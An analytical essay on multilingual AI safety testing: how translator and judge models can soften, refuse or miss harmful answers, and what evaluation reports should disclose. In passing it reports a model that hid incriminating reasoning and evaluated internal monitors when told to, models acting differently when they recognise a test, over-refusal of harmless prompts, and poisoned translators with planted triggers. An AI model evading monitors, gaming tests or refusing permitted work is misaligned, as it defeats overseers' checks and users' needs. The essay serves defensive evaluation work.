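A judge that flags everything would also catch all 29, so the harness needs answers known to be harmless as well. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts that replace letters with lookalike characters. Their jailbreak judge flagged 61% to 70% of responses to plain, harmless requests, so they reported no attack success rates.

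Sending harmless prompts is also a useful check. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of the disguised harmful requests, which looks very safe, but it also refused 99% of harmless requests in the same disguise. In plain text, it had refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. A translator that garbles prompts could produce the same pattern, and an evaluator who sent only harmful prompts wouldn't notice.

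None of the studies discussed here measured how well seeding works in a translated safety test, so it remains a proposal. It mainly requires native speakers' time. Sending harmful text to commercial services also carries risks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that submitting harmful queries for judging often got accounts suspended. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), guidance from an industry body, warns that translation services can leak dangerous material from tests on subjects such as biological weapons.

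### Translating back

An evaluator who can't read Japanese can have a second model translate a Japanese prompt back into English, then compare the result with the original. This would expose a translator that changed "break into" to "open", as long as the translator isn't also used as the second model. To check an English translation of a Japanese answer, the evaluator can have the second model translate it back into Japanese and have software or a Japanese speaker compare the result with the original answer.

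The main weakness of back-translation is that two mistakes can cancel out (*M-GATE*, 2026). A translator writes what is probable, so if a sentence lacks an expected word, the back-translation may restore it. The comparison can also be too coarse to catch an omission. If a 300-word answer loses a ten-word step, the other 290 words still match.

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) measured how often back-translation hides an omission. GPT-4o removed a word or phrase from translations of English COVID-19 text into five languages, and Google Translate translated the results back into English. GPT-4 could still identify the omission in 86.6% of the back-translations. In the rest, the omission had disappeared or GPT-4 had overlooked it.

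They also built a tool that asks questions about a text and compares the answers based on the original with those based on the back-translation. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the answers was 0.84 when the translation had spelling mistakes, 0.75 when it had an omission, and 0.48 when a word had changed to its opposite or a negation had been added or removed. Omissions therefore scored closer to spelling mistakes than to reversals of meaning. The tool took about an hour and a half to check 971 sentences and cost about a dollar, while a simple similarity score took two minutes.

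The choice of back-translator can matter more than the method. Oksanen (2026), in *INVAR-Agri*, planted 5,332 errors in farm machinery manuals in 24 languages and used a small language model to translate the text back into English. Excluding errors that removed a condition such as "after cleaning", 87% were visible in the English. After Oksanen fine-tuned the model on other manuals from the same manufacturer, its translation quality scores rose, but the share of visible errors fell to 67%. The drop was largest for errors that weakened "must" to "should" or "may", from 94% to 30%, apparently because the model had learned the usual wording of such manuals.

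Evaluators who fine-tune a translator on the vocabulary of their own test to protect it against poisoning should therefore use a different model for the back-translation. Even before fine-tuning, back-translation often failed to reveal removed conditions, the closest of these errors to under-translation. Oksanen's totals imply that only about 55% were visible, though another model decided whether the condition was missing, and it may have made mistakes.

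A small model that read the original and the translation side by side found 19% of the planted errors before it was trained for the task and 91% afterwards, including 97% of the removed conditions. After training, it still missed 38% of changed units, and most of its alerts on real Finnish translations were false. An evaluator would have to train such a checker on softened safety answers, which Oksanen didn't test.

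Oksanen also cites earlier research that found back-translation scores agreed well with human ratings of whole translation systems but poorly with ratings of single sentences. Back-translation is therefore more useful for choosing a translator than for finding a single answer that the translator altered.

### A second translator, or none

Translating every answer with two different systems catches errors that only one of them makes. That includes most planted errors, since an attacker would have to poison both systems. None of these studies tested this check on a poisoned translator. The best pair is probably a general language model, which often translates better, and a translation-only model, which won't follow instructions in the text or refuse to translate it.

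If a second translator is used as a check, people have to read the responses on which the judge's labels disagree. Nawal and colleagues had one judge label two translations of the same Igbo and Swahili answers, one by NLLB and one by Microsoft's service, and the labels matched 73% to 90% of the time. At that rate, a test of 1,000 responses would leave 100 to 270 for people to check, though better-resourced languages should produce fewer disagreements.

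The translators can also make the same mistake, as the two commercial services did when both dropped the insult about Einstein in two of three languages. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) found a similar overlap in translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. Two automatic scores ranked the same 3,000 translations by risk. The riskiest fifth contained 139 major errors when the score used back-translation, and 147 when it combined unusual source wording with differences from other models' translations. Both groups contained 128 of the same errors.

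An evaluator can also bypass the translator by having a judge read the answer in its original language. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) did this with GPT-4o because it judged more accurately without translation in preliminary tests. Bell and colleagues usually got better results by translating first, but they used small classifiers and an 8-billion-parameter judge. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), the judge's scores were similar with and without translation for most languages, but translated Zulu answers seemed more supportive of limiting rights than the originals.

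Neither route is always right, so a disagreement is a reason for a person to read the answer. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, a judge called an estimate of a named person's credit score safe in English but unsafe in Hindi, and a human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict. A model's general skill in a language is a poor guide to how well it judges safety in that language. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), the model that did best on a Korean knowledge test was the worst safety judge in Korean.

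Bell and colleagues fine-tuned a general model for translation. This is more a remedy for refusals than a way to detect faults, and the resulting model can still soften the answers it translates.

### Reading what the judge passed

People have to read responses that the judge passed to find out how much harm it missed. In the earlier example, 914 of 1,000 responses pass, and about 32 of those are harmful. A random sample of 100 passed responses would contain three or four harmful ones on average, with about a 2% chance of containing none. Reading that sample takes little work and can reveal that the harness misses a third of the harm.

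The readers have to read the responses in the original language. Of the 32 missed responses, 20 look harmless in English because the translator softened them. People who read the translations could recognise only the other 12, and a sample of 100 would contain none of those 12 about a quarter of the time. Readers also shouldn't see the judge's verdict first, since it may influence them.

Some studies already do this. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer, had annotators look for harm in runs that the automatic evaluator had marked as unsuccessful. A random sample can still miss rare failures. If only one in 500 passed responses is harmful, a sample of 100 will contain no harmful responses about 80% of the time.

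### More judges, harder tests and different prompts

Adding judges helps less than it seems to, because they make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral to another, and 100 people had labelled every item. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they are worth

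k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine were worth about 2.2, and no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same quality would have been right in almost every such case. The best single judge did about as well as the majority vote on one dataset and better on two others.

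Kohli's task wasn't about safety, and people disagree on some of its items, but other studies found similar figures. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and differences in family, prompt style and training didn't remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, though it still outperformed each of its members. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a judge from another family helps more than adding one from the same family.

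A safety evaluator can flag a response if any judge flags it, instead of taking a majority vote. If two judges each miss 15% of harmful responses and their misses have Kohli's correlation of 0.39, about 7% of harmful responses will get past both. That is better than 15%, but if the judges' misses were independent, only about 2% would get past both. The evaluator also gets both judges' false alarms. Disagreement between judges helps the evaluator choose which responses people should read, but agreement isn't a reason to skip the random sample.

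A stress-test set shows whether a judge has known weaknesses. JudgeStressTest, for example, collects responses that at least three of four judges got wrong. It is inexpensive to run, but it contains only hard cases, so it can't provide the error rate for an ordinary test. It is also public, so developers can train judges on it. An evaluator can make a private version by rewriting seeded positives as stories or adding warnings to them.

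Rerunning the judge with a reworded prompt catches verdicts that depend on the wording. Li and colleagues found that wording strongly affects how well a judge resists attacks, so this check is worth the one extra run. It does not replace using a different judge, because Kohli's panel had about the same effective size with all three prompts tried.

### What the harness has to record

All of these checks depend on records. The harness should keep the original text beside every translation so that someone who reads the language can find what is missing. It should also keep every individual verdict. Zhang and colleagues kept individual verdicts for only one of three conditions, so the margins of error they could calculate were wider than their data would have allowed.

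A translator's refusal should have its own label. One part of Zhang and colleagues' harness recorded "could not measure" as "no", so a failed measurement looked like a finding about the model being tested. They fixed this by adding a third value. Software that recognises refusals can be wrong, so a person should read some of the outputs it labels.

The log should also show that each check ran. Zhang and colleagues wrote, tested and documented a screen for unreliable results, but never added it to the program that ran their experiments. When they later applied it to a set of nine results, it rejected four. They list twelve similar faults in their own work, six of which made models look safer than they were. They think this is typical, because nobody looks for a bug when a test shows no successful attacks.

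If the helper model is stored locally, the evaluator can record its exact revision, as Oksanen did, and reuse it. A remote service may change without notice. The evaluator could send it the same seeded positives before and after the main run, which would reveal some changes but miss any that affect only subjects the seeded positives don't cover. This check is a proposal, and none of these studies measured how many changes it would catch.

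| Check | Catches | Misses | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded positives with harmless controls | Large losses in any language | Triggers that no seeded answer contains | Native speakers' time | Controls measured, seeding proposed |
| Back-translation | Changed meanings | Omissions that the second model repairs | Low | Measured, not on safety tests |
| Second translator | Errors and triggers in only one translator | Shared omissions | Reading disagreements | Measured on ordinary errors, not poisoning |
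| Judging the original too | Translator errors | Languages the judge reads badly | One more verdict per answer | Measured, mixed results |
| Translator fine-tuned for translation | Prevents most refusals | Softening | Training | Measured |
| People reading passed responses | Any harm a reader recognises | Rare failures | Highest per response | Established sampling method |
| Judges from several families | Errors particular to one judge | Shared errors | More verdicts, more false alarms | Measured, mostly outside safety |
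| Stress-test set | Known weaknesses | New ones | Low | Measured |
| Different judge prompts | Verdicts that depend on wording | The model's own blind spots | One more run | Measured, mostly outside safety |
| Original texts, refusals and versions on record | Refusals counted as passes, changed models | Anything nobody looks up | Low | Case reports |

### A plan for 1,000 responses in five languages

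Suppose a test translates 40 English prompts into five languages and collects five answers to each. The times below assume that checking a prompt takes one minute, preparing a seeded positive takes ten, and any other text takes three.

| Stage | Task | Number | Native speakers' time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Check every translated prompt against the English | 200 | 3 hours |
| Before | Prepare 29 seeded positives per language | 145 | 24 hours |
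| Before | Prepare 29 harmless controls per language | 145 | 7 hours |
| During | Translate each answer with two kinds of translator, then judge both translations and the original | 3,000 verdicts | None |
| After | Read every answer that any verdict flagged | About 250 | 13 hours |
| After | Read one passed answer to each prompt in each language | 200 | 10 hours |

The total is 57 hours, or about 11 per language. For dangerous subjects such as biological weapons, the translators and judges should run on the evaluator's own machines.

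If the harness misses a seeded positive, the evaluator can tell from the log whether the translator or the judge caused the miss. The evaluator can then replace that helper and repeat the test with new seeded positives. If no better helper exists for a language, people can read more of the answers in that language, or the evaluator can correct the result statistically.

Readers should pick passed answers to each prompt at random and read them in the original language. If none of the 40 answers they read in a language is harmful, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at most about 7% of the passed answers in that language are harmful. With about 50 of the 200 answers flagged, as many as 11 of the other 150 could still be harmful. A claim that the model is almost never harmful would therefore need a much larger sample.

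Taking one of the five answers to each prompt also means that a human reads answers on every subject in every language. If a planted trigger caused both translators and the judge to fail, hiding all five harmful answers to a prompt, the reader would be certain to see one of them. If it hid only one harmful answer, the reader would have a one in five chance of seeing it.

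## What must an evaluation report disclose about its helper models to be trusted?

An evaluation report should name its helper models and their versions, give their error rates in each language and the number of responses that never got a verdict, and state who controls each helper. Without these details, regulators, customers and outside researchers can't tell whether a finding of few harmful responses means the target model is safe or the harness missed harmful ones.

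Anyone who relies on that sentence assumes that the translated prompts still asked for something harmful, that translating the answers preserved any harmful content, and that the judge recognised it. They also assume that the evaluator didn't count a translator's refusal as a safe answer.

Repeating the test with the same helpers won't check these assumptions. Repetition reduces errors due to chance but leaves the helpers' errors in place, so the wrong answer looks more certain. In the earlier example, the true harm rate is 10% and the harness reports 8.6% on average. One run of 1,000 independent responses would typically give a 95% confidence interval of about 6.9% to 10.4%, which includes the true rate. Pooling ten such runs would narrow the interval to about 8.1% to 9.2%, which excludes it.

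A few extra figures would let readers adjust a reported harm rate for the helper models' errors and refusals. Suppose a report gives a harm rate of 2%, because the judge flagged 19 of 940 responses. The evaluator adds that people confirmed all 19 flags, that the harness caught 40 of 50 known harmful responses planted as a test, and that the translator refused another 60 responses, so they were never judged. A reader can estimate that about 24 of the judged responses were harmful (19 / 0.8). The overall rate is then about 2.4% if none of the 60 unjudged responses was harmful and 8.4% if all of them were, which a regulator who would accept 2% might reject.

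### What developers publish now

Developers usually describe a new model's tests in a system card. A small sample from two cards published in September 2026 gives some idea of present practice. It covers OpenAI's own tests of harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection, one of Anthropic's internal capability tests, and METR's outside assessment of the same Anthropic model. Other parts of the cards may disclose more.

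OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives useful detail about the attacker models. It names one of them, GPT-Red, and says that half of the prompts in the fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker OpenAI hadn't used to produce training data. OpenAI also notes that these prompts were meant to defeat earlier GPT models, so the choice of prompts partly explains those models' lower scores.

OpenAI discloses much less about the judges. It mentions "graders" but, for these tests, doesn't name them, give their versions or report their agreement with people. It warns that graders and policies change over time, so readers generally shouldn't compare scores from different cards. In one jailbreak test, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts. The judge could wrongly flag a safe answer on any attempt, so readers would need its false positive rate to interpret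 the result. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the attackers ever declined to attack, or how it would count those turns.

In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when told to. If a monitor caught 80% of the older model's misbehaviour and 40% of the newer one's, flags would halve even if behaviour hadn't changed. Astra also did better on other tests, so it probably did improve, but readers can't tell by how much without knowing how much the monitor missed for each model.

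Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes CoBench, a test in which a model looks for the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers have already solved. Another model grades the answers against the known causes, which is easier than judging harm without an answer key. The card doesn't name the grader or report how closely it agrees with people, though it refers readers to a separate risk report for more detail.

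Anthropic is more open about the limits of another helper, the simulated targets in a test of influence campaigns. Mythos 5.1 without its safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with a higher level of risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were not human.

Publishing a judge's criteria also makes criticism possible. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the later card for Mythos 5.2. A judge scored transcripts from 1 to 10 on whether the model treated a situation as a test and let this affect its choices, and 43% scored 6 or higher. Because Anthropic had published the scale and the threshold, cheema could argue that the wording was confusing and the results incomplete.

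None of the sampled tests mentions a translator. Perhaps they didn't need one, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't say which languages these tests covered.

### Do helper models go unexamined?

*Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test items, 27 of which concerned safety. Native speakers wrote all the text in only eight. Translation from English was the most common way to produce the rest.

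Some benchmark papers do examine their translators. SafetyBench reports switching from ChatGPT to Baidu Translate because ChatGPT refused to translate unsafe content and sometimes altered unsafe answers. LinguaSafe measured translation errors and used a language model and human reviewers to correct them, which cut the error rate from 71% to 12% in Bengali and from 36% to 3% in Malay. A reader who knows only that a Bengali test is "translated" can't tell whether its error rate is closer to 71% or 12%.

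The review also describes a judge that fails in one language. RabakBench tested safety classifiers on text from Singapore and scored them by F1, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful items caught. WildGuard scored 78.89% in Singlish but 2.32% in Tamil. An average of the two would hide the failure in Tamil.

Reporting results by language is already common among these benchmarks. Mustafa and Wu gave 19 of the 27 safety benchmarks full marks for it, and all seven that got no marks covered only one language. The marks are approximate, since a second reader who rescored 12 of the 37 benchmarks gave the same mark only 51% of the time. Mustafa and Wu scored nine qualities, such as coverage of dialects and attention to false positives, but not whether a benchmark named its judge or translator.

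Many researchers have compared judge models with people, but a developer can still publish a safety score without saying how its own judge performed. Few researchers have examined translators. SafetyBench, LinguaSafe and the joint exercise by government institutes are exceptions, but they mostly checked the translation of test material into other languages. An evaluator also needs to know what happens when a translator turns harmful answers into English.

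### What official and industry guidance recommends

Governments have published fairly detailed advice on judges. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which has changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance recommends checking a judge's verdicts against human verdicts on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges and measuring their agreement. Evaluators should keep the judge's logs as well as the target model's, and record the model version, provider, prompts and scoring settings.

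The Network also warns that the same model can behave differently depending on which company runs it. A provider may compress the model to save computing power, limit how much text it can read, or change its settings. In its guidance, the Network makes this point about the model being tested, but it also applies to a hosted judge or translator.

However, this advice is mainly for tests of what models can do. It doesn't cover red-teaming, refusal tests or tests of how a model tends to behave, so it doesn't formally apply to most tests for harmful responses. It also has no advice on translators. It sensibly recommends using the same judge for every model in a comparison, but the evaluator would still need to report the judge's error rates for each model, since these can differ.

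The guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that was open for comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces the draft. One of the draft's three sections covers analysing and reporting results, but the announcement doesn't mention judges or translators. NIST released separate draft templates for public AI documentation in July, and a template would be a convenient place to ask for each helper's name and error rates.

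The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets broader requirements. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects the target model's behaviour rather than a fault in the test, and externally valid if it also holds outside the test. A translator that softens harmful answers would undermine internal validity, but the result could still be reproducible with the same translator, so reproducibility alone doesn't rule out a faulty helper.

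The most relevant advice on multilingual tests comes from the Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief on weapons and cyber risks, which recommends checking judges separately in each language and cultural context. The brief also recommends that evaluators report results by language, type of harm and method of attack, along with how much the human raters disagreed.

The Forum warns about leaks and about changes of meaning in translated benchmarks, but it doesn't discuss translators that soften harmful text or refuse to translate it. It also proposes standard datasheets that would describe an evaluation's threat model, baseline, language context, cultural assumptions and handling rules. An evaluator could complete such a datasheet without naming the judge or the translator.

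### Who controls the helper?

A developer that uses its own model to judge its other models has a conflict of interest. Favouritism within a model family is probably a small part of the problem, because the developer also knows how the judge works, can train the target model against it, and decides which results to publish. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. Its system card includes a review by Claude of the alignment assessment, and its *Risk Report* (2026) includes a similar review of the risk assessment. Such a review may find real mistakes, but it is not independent, because the same company made the reviewer and the models under review.

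Outside assessments can also depend on the developer's helper models. METR based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, questionnaire answers and an interview with a staff member. It had ten working days of access to run a small number of its own tests. Any mistakes by Anthropic's judge models in the benchmark scores could have affected METR's conclusions. METR made this dependence clear in its statement by listing the information it used. It also mentioned one source it couldn't disclose and explained that the assessment wasn't meant to verify compliance with Anthropic's risk thresholds.

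An auditor who runs every test may still rely on the developer if a helper model runs on the developer's servers. For example, an auditor might test one of a company's models and translate the answers with another model that the company hosts. The company's systems then process the answers, and sometimes the test prompts, so the company could learn what the test contains. Its filters or later updates could also change the result. The auditor can avoid this by running another organisation's translator on the auditor's own machines.

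A hosted helper may not be the model the auditor thinks it is. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but a safety test may consist largely of sensitive topics. An auditor who measured Fable 5's accuracy as a judge on mild examples could end up using Opus 4.8 to judge the dangerous ones.

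Vendors can also change a hosted helper model quickly, even during a test. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 includes a changelog entry, dated two days after publication, about a change to one set of safeguards. These safeguards concerned work on developing AI models, so the change may not have affected translation or judging.

An average can hide a change like this. Suppose 10% of a target model's responses are harmful, and the harness catches 80% of the harmful ones in the first 500 responses but only 40% in the next 500. With no false alarms, the overall reported rate is 6%. If the evaluator publishes the results by date, readers will see the rate fall from 8% to 4%. If the prompts were in random order, a drop that large is unlikely to be chance and is a reason to check the helper models.

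### The case against publishing everything

If an evaluator publishes a judge, developers and attackers can practise on it. Gao's experiment with HarmBench's classifier showed how much an attacker can gain from access to a judge's weights. Developers can also train a model to satisfy a known judge without making the model safer. Under Goodhart's law, a measure can stop being a good one when people treat it as a target. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) applies this principle to AI evaluation, according to an article in Corporate Compliance Insights.

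NIST withholds test material for a similar reason. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen in advance, starting with models that handle images as well as text.

Releasing transcripts has risks. A successful attack on a model may produce working instructions for a weapon, and publishing the translation makes them available in a second language. The Frontier Model Forum notes that export controls may restrict who can see some test material, even among reviewers. Transcripts can also contain private information if the prompts come from real conversations.

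These are good reasons to withhold harmful text and, in some cases, a judge's weights or instructions, but weak reasons to withhold error rates. An attacker gains a little from knowing that a judge misses 20% of harmful answers in Japanese, but still doesn't know which ones. The number of responses the translator refused is even less useful to an attacker.

An independent auditor can stop developers from training against its judge by keeping it secret from them. But a developer that hides its own judge from the public can still train against it, and outsiders lose the chance to find its weaknesses. The developer has a better reason for secrecy if the same judge also protects its public product, because attackers could practise against a disclosed judge.

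As a compromise, an evaluator could use two judges, publishing one and keeping the other private. If later target models score better on the public judge but not on the private one, their developers may have tuned them to the public judge, intentionally or not. None of the work discussed here has tested this proposal, and it would work only if the two judges don't share weaknesses.

The other compromise is to give sensitive material only to auditors. A reasonable division might look like this:

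| Detail | Public | Auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Name, version, provider and dates of use of each helper | Yes, except for a private second judge | Yes |
| Links between each helper's owner and the target model's developer | Yes | Yes |
| Catch rate and false positive rate in each language, with sample sizes | Yes | Yes |
| Responses with no verdict, by language and reason | Yes | Yes |
| Judge's instructions | Yes, unless the evaluator will reuse them in private tests | Yes |
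| Harmful prompts, answers and translations | Only examples that are safe to release | Yes, on secure machines |
| Seeded positives | No | Yes |

Disclosure to auditors helps the public only if the auditors can investigate what they receive. They need the original answers as well as the translations, people who can read both, and the right to choose which responses to check. A developer that chose the sample could leave out the cases its judge got wrong. The auditors should also publish what they saw and what they couldn't check, as METR did. Otherwise, readers would have to trust the auditors the same way they had to trust the developer's helper models.
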